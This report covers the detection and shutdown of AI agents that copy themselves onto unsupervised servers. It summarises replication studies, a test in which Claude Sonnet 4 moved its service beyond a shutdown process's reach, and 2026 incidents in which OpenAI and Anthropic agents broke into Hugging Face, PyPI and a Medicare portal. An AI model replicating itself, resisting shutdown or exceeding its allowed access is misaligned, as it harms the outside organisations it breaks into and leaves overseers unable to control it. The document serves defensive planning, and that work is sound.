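# Shutting Down AI Agents That Have Copied Themselves onto Unsupervised Cloud Servers

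## What a self-replicating agent is and what it depends on

A self-replicating AI agent is a program that uses a language model to set up a working copy of itself on another machine. The language model, a system such as Claude or GPT that takes in text and produces text, picks an action. Software around the model carries out the action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the result so the model can pick the next one. A program that works through many steps in this way is an *agent*. Since early 2026, many people have run agents around the clock on home computers and rented servers, and getting one to copy itself to a new server takes little skill. If a copy keeps running with nobody in charge of it, somebody has to find it and stop it, and it is not obvious who that would be.

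Work on shutting down self-replicating agents is so far mostly planning ahead. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, as Financial Express reported in *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* (2026). The planning can sensibly start with what an agent needs to run, since most of those things belong to somebody who could take them away.

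### The parts of an agent

The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free open-source program that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw is an *agent framework*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. It does not contain a model, so it usually sends text over the internet to a *model provider*, a company that runs a model and sends back the answer. Running a model to get an output is called *inference*, and one request for it is an *inference call*. Each request carries an *API key*, a secret code that identifies the customer so that the provider can bill them.

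A folder of plain text files distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* lists separate files for operating instructions, persona and tone, the agent's name, the user's preferences, long-term memory and a daily log. These are the agent's *identity files*. The framework loads the main ones into the model's context at the start of every session, and the agent can edit them as it works.

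Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several such agents on rented virtual machines. Its description of them, *OpenClaw AI Agents*, gives two details that matter for shutdown. First, the framework prompts the model about every 30 minutes, a "heartbeat" that lets the agent check its email or do maintenance while no person is talking to it. Second, the model can be replaced. One of the lab's agents runs on Claude Opus 4 and two run on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all with the same framework and the same sort of files.

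An agent also needs a machine to run on. The company or person that owns the machine is the *host*. The agent usually needs money too, because hosts charge rent and model providers charge for inference. Some hosts offer small servers for free, so a new copy may be able to run for a while without its own money.

### A harmless copy

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the AI safety writer Egg Syntax, gives a deliberately mundane example of how the copying works. Alice creates an OpenClaw agent named BobClaw and tells it to copy itself onto DigitalOcean, an ordinary cloud company where she has an account. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login details to rent a virtual server, installs the public OpenClaw software there, copies its identity files across and starts the new instance. By morning there are two BobClaws with the same personality and roughly the same goals.

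This example involves no break-in. OpenClaw documents moving an agent to a new machine as routine maintenance, alongside instructions for backups. The example is also easier than many real cases would be, because Alice already has an account, so BobClaw doesn't face the anti-bot checks for opening a new one. One reader of the essay objected that agents often fail those checks.

The example leaves out the API key, which is important for anyone who wants to stop a copy. OpenClaw stores the model's credentials outside the folder of identity files, and its documentation warns users never to put API keys in that folder. A server with only the framework and the identity files therefore does nothing until the second BobClaw also has an API key. It could use Alice's, in which case the provider would see two instances on one customer's bill, or a different key, which somebody or something would have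 had to obtain.

Egg Syntax starts to worry when Alice is no longer involved, either because she has stopped paying attention or because the copy runs somewhere she cannot reach, and worries more if the copy runs scams or uses a lot of resources. Egg Syntax expects cryptocurrency fraud, phishing, spam and theft of computing time. People already do all of this, but agents could do it more cheaply and in greater volume. Egg Syntax compares the threat to that of computer viruses, which cost the world a lot of money and damage trust but do not threaten civilisation.

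Copies of an agent can come to differ, because changing a line in a text file is enough to create a "mutation", and the versions that spread best will make up more and more of the population. An agent can also rewrite its files on purpose, which no ordinary virus can do. The *replication number*, R, a measure from the study of epidemics, is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. The population grows if R is above 1. At R = 0.8, 100 copies produce 80, which produce 64, and the population eventually dies out. At R = 1.2, 100 copies produce 120, which produce 144. Egg Syntax argues for early preparation because responders may be able to eliminate a small, uniform population but may find a large, varied one much harder or even impossible to eliminate.

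### Text files or a whole model

BobClaw is an *API-dependent agent* because it copies only its own files and still calls a model provider for inference. A *weight-carrying agent* also copies the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without anyone else's permission.

The difference in bulk is enormous. Egg Syntax puts the identity files of a typical OpenClaw agent at about 50 kilobytes. OpenClaw's default settings point to a similar size: the framework loads at most 20,000 characters from any one of the main files and 60,000 from all of them together, which in English is about 60 kilobytes. (Those are limits on what the model gets to read at the start. The daily logs on the disk can run to more.) For a model, the arithmetic is the number of parameters times the space each one takes up. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, a model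 with 500 billion parameters comes to

500,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 1 terabyte.

That is 20 million times the size of the identity files. Egg Syntax, allowing generously for accumulated history, assumes a full megabyte of text and still gets a ratio of a million to one. The essay reckons with a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, and the same speed gives these times for other loads:

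| What the agent moves | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Identity files | 50 KB | 0.04 seconds |
| Identity files with a long history | 1 MB | 0.8 seconds |
| Weights, 9 billion parameters at 16 bits | 18 GB | 4 hours |
| Weights, 30 billion parameters at 16 bits | 60 GB | 13 hours |
| Weights, 500 billion parameters at 16 bits | 1 TB | 9 days |

The bottom row does not always apply, though. Between two data centres with a link of 10 gigabits per second, the same terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send. The agent also may not have to send the weights from its old machine. Many developers publish *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, so a weight-carrying agent can download a new copy from a public site, as Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic. Only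 a model that its maker keeps private has to be stolen first, and Egg Syntax considers that theft difficult for current systems, partly because the files are large and partly because some companies have begun to guard against it.

The receiving computer is a harder obstacle to overcome. To run a model at a useful speed, it has to hold the weights in fast memory. A server with eight graphics processors of 80 gigabytes each has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so the terabyte model needs two such servers, which are expensive to rent. Smaller models need much less memory, and people commonly compress weights from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the sizes in the table to a quarter. For this reason, Zhou and Freeman looked at models of 30 billion parameters and below, and at hardware as basic as off-brand Android TV boxes. Smaller models are also less capable, so a weight-carrying agent has to trade the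 quality of its model against the number of machines that can run it.

An API-dependent copy can run on the cheapest server available, where it looks much like any other small web application, but it needs a response from a model provider for every step. A weight-carrying copy needs no model provider or API key, but it needs far more from its host. An agent can also switch from one type to the other. In a reply to readers, Egg Syntax expected early cases to call the leading commercial models, and expected agents to shift towards running their own as open-weight models improve. An in-between case already exists, since several competing companies may serve the same open-weight model, and an agent that loses its account with one can try another.

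### Earlier versions of the idea, and a quarrel over its name

Most earlier writing on AI replication pictured a model copying its own weights out of the laboratory. Egg Syntax's essay clearly described an easier route, in which an agent copies only the software around the model and reaches the model through an API. But two weeks after publication a reader pointed to an older essay, *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, and a week later Egg Syntax learned of RepliBench, a set of tests for replication abilities that Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025. RepliBench deals mainly with agents that copy weights, but it includes the easier route under the label "API only". Egg Syntax added a note to the essay crediting the RepliBench team with conceiving of the problem first. A former member of the institute remarked in the discussion that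 the published work had little on copying the software around a model, although the institute had analysed it internally.

One reader objected to the name "personality self-replicator" because researchers who study language models use "persona" to mean a character that arises from a prompt and a particular set of weights together, and such characters can spread in their own ways. The reader wanted a name reflecting that OpenClaw users run a "scaffolded system", meaning a model plus its tools, prompts and memory. Egg Syntax agreed that the resemblance between "personality" and "persona" was unfortunate but thought the proposed name was worse, since a scaffolded system includes the model. In conversation, people kept missing that the model stays where it is and that only a handful of identity files has to be transferred, because the new copy can download nearly everything else from a public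 site.

Both sides have a point, but a responder needs to know what the agent lacks, and "personality" describes only what it copies. "API-dependent" at least gives the responder a place to start looking, which is the API the agent relies on.

### When nobody is in charge

An agent is *unsupervised* if no person both watches it and can stop it. The second BobClaw is still supervised while Alice sleeps, even though it is briefly unwatched, because she knows it exists and can delete the server in the morning. But if she forgets about it, and the server is on a free plan with no bill to remind her, the copy could run for months. This is probably the most benign way for a copy to become unsupervised, because a message from the hosting company may be enough to fix the problem.

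An owner may also know that a copy is running but be unable to reach it. The copy may be in an account she has no password for, or on *decentralised compute*, a network in which many independent operators rent out machines, usually for cryptocurrency, with no single company in charge. Egg Syntax started thinking about the problem because of one such project, Moltbunker, whose makers advertised a way for agents to replicate across such a network "without centralized gatekeepers". Egg Syntax thought Moltbunker itself was probably a crypto scam, but found it plausible that someone would build a working equivalent within a year or so.

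Some copies never had a human owner because another agent set them up. Bau Lab's agent Flux, for example, was created through a conversation with Ash, another of the lab's agents, rather than being set up by a person. Flux is hardly out of control, because it has the lab's researchers around it. But if a copy of a copy turned up on a server unconnected to any lab, a search for the person who installed it would find no one.

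Whether anyone controls an agent now matters more than how it got into its current state. Asked whether the concern was agents that copy themselves spontaneously or agents that people instruct to do so, Egg Syntax answered that it was agents "acting and replicating outside human control", however they got there. A fraudster who launches a hundred copies and monitors them is supervising them, even if badly, and the police then have a suspect who can be made to switch them off. Supervision also has to be judged separately for each copy, because Alice may have the first BobClaw on her desk while copies of its copies run on servers she doesn't know about.

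### Who holds what the agent needs

If no owner is there to stop a copy, responders have to turn to the parties that supply it. The most direct step is a *takedown*, in which a company removes or suspends a server, account or service, stopping whatever ran on it. Ordinary hosting companies do this routinely, but a *bulletproof host* knowingly ignores complaints and legal requests. Sometimes responders cannot tell which host to ask, as with an *onion service*, a site reachable only through the Tor network, which hides the server's location. If an agent has broken into a machine, the host is a victim and may not know the agent is there.

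The framework is the dependency that is hardest for anyone to control. Egg Syntax counted about 51,000 public copies of the OpenClaw code in March 2026, so its developers could not withdraw it even if they wanted to.

| What the agent needs | Who controls it | API-dependent agent | Weight-carrying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The hosting company; the machine's owner, if the agent broke in; many separate operators on decentralised compute | Affected: needs a server, but a small and cheap one will do | Affected: needs a machine with enough memory and computing power for its model |
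| Inference | The model provider, through accounts and API keys; for open-weight models, whoever holds a copy of the weights | Affected at every step | Not affected once the weights are in place; sites that publish weights control only new downloads |
| Money | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency services; hosts and providers, where they give service free | Affected: pays for server and inference, unless it has free service or someone else's account | Affected: pays for a costlier server and no inference; pays nothing on a machine it has broken into |
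| Framework software | The developers and the sites that distribute it, but only in part, because anyone can keep a copy | Affected: needs it to act at all | Affected in the same way |

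## Judging the threat: what replication tests have shown

The case for preparing depends on how well today's agents can copy themselves. Several research groups have tested this in closed-off networks and found success rates from 0% to 81%. The rates are hard to compare because the tests differed. Some groups gave the agent access to a second machine, while others made it break in. The groups also differed in whether they counted a copy as soon as it answered a request or checked whether it could make another copy.

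### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench, the test suite from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to test these abilities. They concluded in April 2025 that the five leading models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many parts of the process and were improving rapidly.

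AISI reported that the models did well at tasks such as navigating a cloud company's website but struggled to install copies and to keep access to the machines they were on. One of the harder tasks, Recursive Replication, has an agent place copies of itself across a network and then tests whether a copy can do the same.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent with only a 7% chance at each attempt would score 52%.

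AISI also does not claim that an agent able to do each part of the task could do the whole task. If an agent completes each of four steps 60% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes all four only 13% of the time.

Scores have climbed quickly since then. Air and colleagues cite AISI's December 2025 trends report, which put success on its replication tests at about 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. AISI attached a warning about real-world conditions to these figures too.

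### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence at once in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They built 32 agents on different open-weight models and told each one to copy itself to another machine. The copy had to include the weights, run separately from the original and respond to requests. Each agent had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded.

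Larger models succeeded more often, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each model had ten trials, so 10% is a single success, and the exact rates for the weaker models don't mean much. That a model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded at all is more important than those rates.

The agent already had access to the target, a walled-off compartment on a physical server in the researchers' own laboratory, so it did not have to rent a server, pay for it or get past an anti-bot check. The test resembles the BobClaw example, where Alice's account was already open, except that here the agent had to move a whole model.

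Pan and colleagues mostly left out commercial models because a copy that calls OpenAI's servers stops when OpenAI turns those servers off. By their definition, the second BobClaw would not count as a self-replication. It does count for a responder, but an API-dependent agent should be easier to stop for the same reason they excluded it.

### Agents that have to break in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published tests in which an agent had to break into a server, install a model there and get it to answer requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with both open-weight and commercial models.

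The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT could not, because their weights stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so those agents installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The study's most striking result, a rise from 6% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), comes from runs in which Claude installed Qwen rather than copying itself.

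The counts at each stage show where the improvement came from:

| Model doing the work | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Got the weights onto it | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

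Claude Opus 4 broke in every time, so the later gains came from moving large files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. OpenAI's models improved too, from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its rate to 15%.

If Anthropic cut off a Claude agent that was spreading this way, the agent would stop but the Qwen copies would keep running. Those copies would be worse at spreading than the agent that installed them, since Qwen's success rate is 19% or less, compared with Claude's 81%. When the researchers had copies of Qwen3.5-122B attack a new server, 9% of the attempts produced another working copy, and 6% did at the next step.

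The researchers also ran a chain of copies across four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the first server. It broke into the second and started a copy there, which broke into the third, and so on to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers ended the test while the last copy was still working.

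However, the servers were easy targets. The researchers had planted one simple weakness in each and left out the defences a company would normally have, and the agent knew the address of its next target in advance. Each web application also held login details for the machine it ran on, which real ones rarely do. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in comments to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the study was valuable, but expected far less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

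O'Reilly's objection is strong against the absolute rates but weaker against the trend, because all the Claude models faced the same easy target. Another outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, told Live Science that the trajectory was the new part (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In Palisade's simulator of such a spread, the number of copies reaches about 13,000 in twelve hours, equivalent to doubling every 53 minutes without a break. That should be read as an upper limit, because growth at that pace requires thousands of vulnerable servers with large graphics processors and requires that nobody remove any copies. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find such servers on the open internet, and they think finding them is probably the main bottleneck. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B alone take up about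 119 gigabytes, and few servers reachable from the internet have the hardware to run the model.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an agent spread for much longer. Their worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, used an open-weight model that fits on one data-centre graphics processor. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 machines with planted weaknesses. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

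The researchers made replication easier in two ways. The agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so they built copying tools for it, and with those it succeeded on 88% of the machines it had broken into. In the main runs, they also provided a shared pool of graphics processors to run inference for the copies. In a separate test of whether a copy could set up its own model, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded.

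The agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so Guan and colleagues checked the machines directly instead of trusting its logs. They also deliberately did not help it hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It judges that ordinary measures still interrupt the spread, including isolating machines, revoking stolen credentials and patching.

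### Television boxes and a forecast for the end of 2026

In a study published for Anthropic on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman used much weaker hardware. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Fortune). No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it.

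*Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that the model ran at only 0.39 tokens per second, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes, and an agent needs a reply for every step. A Czech account, *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (volny.centrum.cz), reports that the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get inference running and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours.

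Zhou and Freeman ran the copying experiment separately from the TV boxes, on eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. They started a worm on one of the machines. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the whole sequence.

GLM-5.2 worked from its own server and set up a much smaller model, a version of Llama, on every device it reached, as Freedom Bunker notes. It did not copy itself, because no TV box could hold a model of its size. The successful runs had a central point, the server running GLM-5.2, whereas Anthropic's main warning about such a replicator is that it has "no centralized point to shut off", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The small models left on the devices could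 not have carried on alone, if the small models in the study's other tests are any guide.

The warning depends on small models catching up. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from past progress and estimated that a model small enough for cheap devices could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds the prediction that small agents carrying their own weights will follow soon afterwards. The estimate was only days old in mid-October, so there has been little time for new evidence to confirm or refute it. Even if it comes true, it will show only that a small model can do what GLM-5.2 did in a simplified network.

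Small models may also get better without new training. When a model with 9 billion parameters left notes for later copies of itself, its success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. This is a mild version of the self-editing that worried Egg Syntax, because the copies improved through the notes while their weights stayed the same.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, said on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports his three complaints: the researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. All three are accurate, and Anthropic itself calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. According to a Russian report, *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), the researchers deliberately required no login because earlier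 work had covered breaking in, and they concentrated on whether a model could get itself running on an unfamiliar device.

Kurtzer's complaints therefore weaken the forecast more than the set-up results. A working replicator has to find targets, break in and install itself in one continuous run, and the study did not test all three steps together on real devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also reports that the experiments did not demonstrate autonomous replication through commercial data centres. Palisade's chain ran on four commercial cloud servers, but the researchers had rented all of them.

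A population of agents on household devices would also have little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million machines. According to volny.centrum.cz, a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but its combined computing power would equal at most about 40 high-end graphics processors. Removing that many copies would be hard, but each one would run very slowly.

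### Copying without being told to

Most of these agents copied themselves because someone told them to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models without that instruction. Each model looked after a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that can start extra copies of a program on request. In one task, traffic to the service grew too heavy. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, including the agent's own. Each model attempted each task ten times.

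Claude Sonnet 4 started new copies in all ten trials of the shutdown task. In four of them, it also moved its service to a separate deployment that the shutdown process could not reach. It made more copies than the task required in nine of the ten trials, although it never did so in the traffic task. Llama 3.1 70B made no copies under threat of shutdown. Across both tasks, more than half of the models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

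"Uncontrolled" seems too strong. The agent was instructed to keep its service continuously available as its primary mission, and to act if the number of running copies fell. It also had permission to manage the cluster, where starting more copies is the normal remedy. A human administrator with the same instructions might well have done the same. The excess copies and the move to a separate deployment are more worrying, because both show how an ordinary goal can lead an agent to replicate further than its owner expected.

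In a variation on the traffic task, the researchers told the agents not to use any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials. They took this as a sign that pressure to survive can override a restriction, but a difference of one trial in ten is too small to support that conclusion.

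The Fudan group reported some successful runs in which an agent learned of a planned shutdown during unrelated work and copied itself without explicit instructions. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own evaluations, even as the measured ability to replicate rose steeply. So researchers can create situations that lead agents to copy themselves, but there is little evidence that agents tend to do it in ordinary use. This shouldn't reassure a responder much, since a person can tell an agent to copy itself and then leave it unattended.

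### Lasting for weeks

An agent that can copy itself within hours may still disappear within days. To last for weeks, it has to keep everything it depends on and replace copies faster than people remove them. The tests provide much less evidence about this than about copying. The Palisade chain ran for under three hours, and the week-long runs by Guan and colleagues took place on a network built to be vulnerable. RepliBench did test whether models could keep access to a machine, and in 2025 that was one of their weakest abilities.

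METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded in a 2026 report that models could now start small rogue deployments inside AI companies, according to the podcast host Wiblin. Keeping one running while staff actively investigate it would be harder than starting it.

No population of agents has been publicly confirmed to sustain itself outside a laboratory. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic has stressed that its own experiments did not show a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because API-dependent copies are easy to overlook.

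## Finding an unsupervised agent and confirming what it is

In *Personality Self-Replicators*, Egg Syntax writes that the first challenge in shutting down an unsupervised copy is noticing it. If it does no visible harm, it is "just another cloud-hosted web app that makes LLM calls", and many ordinary businesses run similar apps. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot also runs on a small rented server and sends text to a model provider all day.

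A suspicious server's traffic won't show whether a person is in charge of the agent. BobClaw's calls look the same whether Alice is watching it, is asleep or has forgotten it exists. Someone still has to find out who owns the agent, mostly by asking people.

### What each observer can see

The host knows who opened an account, how they pay and when they rent new servers. It can also see where a server sends its traffic, but usually not what the messages contain, because calls to a model provider are encrypted. The heartbeat of an idle OpenClaw agent would show up as regular calls to its model provider, day and night.

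Egg Syntax recommends that hosts prepare to detect servers that call model providers frequently, and then monitor those servers for dangerous characteristics. Call frequency alone doesn't rule out many servers, since a popular chatbot calls its provider far more often than an idle agent does. A better sign of replication would be a server that rents a second server, which then downloads an agent framework and starts calling a model provider within minutes. Companies that automate their own servers can also produce this pattern, but fewer customers would produce it than call model providers frequently.

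Outgoing connections do sometimes reveal an agent. A reader's comment under an article by the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) describes a technical paper from Alibaba, in which a model under training connected to the outside internet and tried to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's cloud security team spotted the connections. Mining is easy to recognize as suspicious because a server meant for training a model has no reason to do it. Calls to a model provider are harder to judge, since an ordinary web application may also need to make them.

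Agents that carry their own model weights should be easier to spot because copying the weights creates so much traffic. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said, in comments quoted by Futurism, that for a skilled attacker, sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network with each newly hacked machine would be like "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". A transfer of that size would fill a 1-gigabit-per-second link for about 13 minutes. In an office where people mostly send email and documents, a network administrator with any monitoring should see it.

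His argument is about company networks, and it is weaker for a cloud host whose customers download open-weight models every day. An agent that downloads its weights from the usual public site looks like any other customer. Compression also helps the agent by shrinking a 30-billion-parameter model to about 15 gigabytes. But an agent that carries its own weights then has to keep running the model, which puts a heavy, continuous load on the machine. If the agent broke into the machine, the owner might notice the slowdown or a higher electricity bill.

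O'Reilly's argument doesn't work for an API-dependent agent. The agent's identity files take up less space than a typical photograph. The new server also has to download the framework, but so does any server where someone installs OpenClaw.

The model provider sees much more of an API-dependent agent because it receives the text of the agent's calls. OpenClaw loads the identity files at the start of every session, so two copies of one agent would send the provider almost the same long passage from two different servers, perhaps on two different API keys. A provider could search for such repeated passages, which would remain mostly the same after small edits to the files. The search fails if the copies use different providers or run their own models, and Egg Syntax also expects that agents could disguise their calls.

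Providers already screen for dangerous requests, but a quiet replicator may not make any. Anthropic tested its safeguards against three break-ins by its own models, described in the next part of this section, and found that the filters on a released model would have blocked all three. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one, because that reasoning led it to treat the whole environment as a simulation. A copy that answers email and pays for its server would give the filters and the monitor very little to flag.

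Internet-wide scanners, programs that try one address after another and record which ones respond, can find some agents from outside. Some OpenClaw users leave the agent's control page open to the internet by mistake. Krebs on Security reported in March 2026 that a cursory search by O'Reilly had found hundreds of these pages. OpenClaw's use was growing quickly, so this early count shouldn't be used as an estimate of today's number. An open control page exposes the agent's full configuration, including its API keys, from which a responder could learn which provider to contact. But a scan finds only badly configured agents, and most of those probably have an owner who made a mistake.

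The last group of observers is victims, who may see failed logins, unfamiliar accounts or changed files. They can detect the agent only if it attacks or defrauds somebody and they are looking for such signs.

### How long it took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how quickly victims and developers notice an agent that has entered systems it shouldn't. In these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic agents got into other organisations' systems during tests or training. Nobody was watching the agents closely, and outsiders had to deal with the results, though these were not escaped, self-replicating agents.

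The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, with some of their safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

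Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of several signals revealed the attack. Its staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the attackers' actions had failed, so much of the log recorded unsuccessful attempts. Hugging Face closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could say that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose it was or which model it used. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that only OpenAI could supply those details.

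OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to the Hugging Face break-in, nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat had passed and the FBI knew of it.

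OpenAI had received warnings for weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's own technical report, which lists them. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory as a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the network. Staff traced the probing to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

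OpenAI's sensors worked reasonably well, but people misinterpreted the alarms. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July response did not understand the significance of the message board, although a team at the company had seen it in May. A host or model provider that gets one odd signal about a customer's server will usually know far less than OpenAI's staff did.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR later found roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack, although people first assumed there were only one or two.

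OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload on the responsible family of models was shut down. Six days later, they found one more version of the model still running with little traffic and shut it down too.

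The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The test instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

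In one of the three cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. PyPI removed the package long before anyone at Anthropic found out about it, and did so without knowing that the author was an AI agent.

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unrecognised at Anthropic for about seven months. None of the runs involved more than about 34 hours of active work, so those from January and April had finished long before anyone looked for them.

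OpenAI's company-wide search was the third to turn up an incident. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal refused it some information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from government documents. The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of runs, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

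The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records. But the government's systems never detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

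| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew its agent was responsible | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic, in a later review; PyPI removed one package | 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
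| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, in a second review | August | About 7 months |

Delays like these would matter more with an agent that copies itself. A population that started from one copy and doubled every week would have two or three copies after nine days and about 200 after 54 days.

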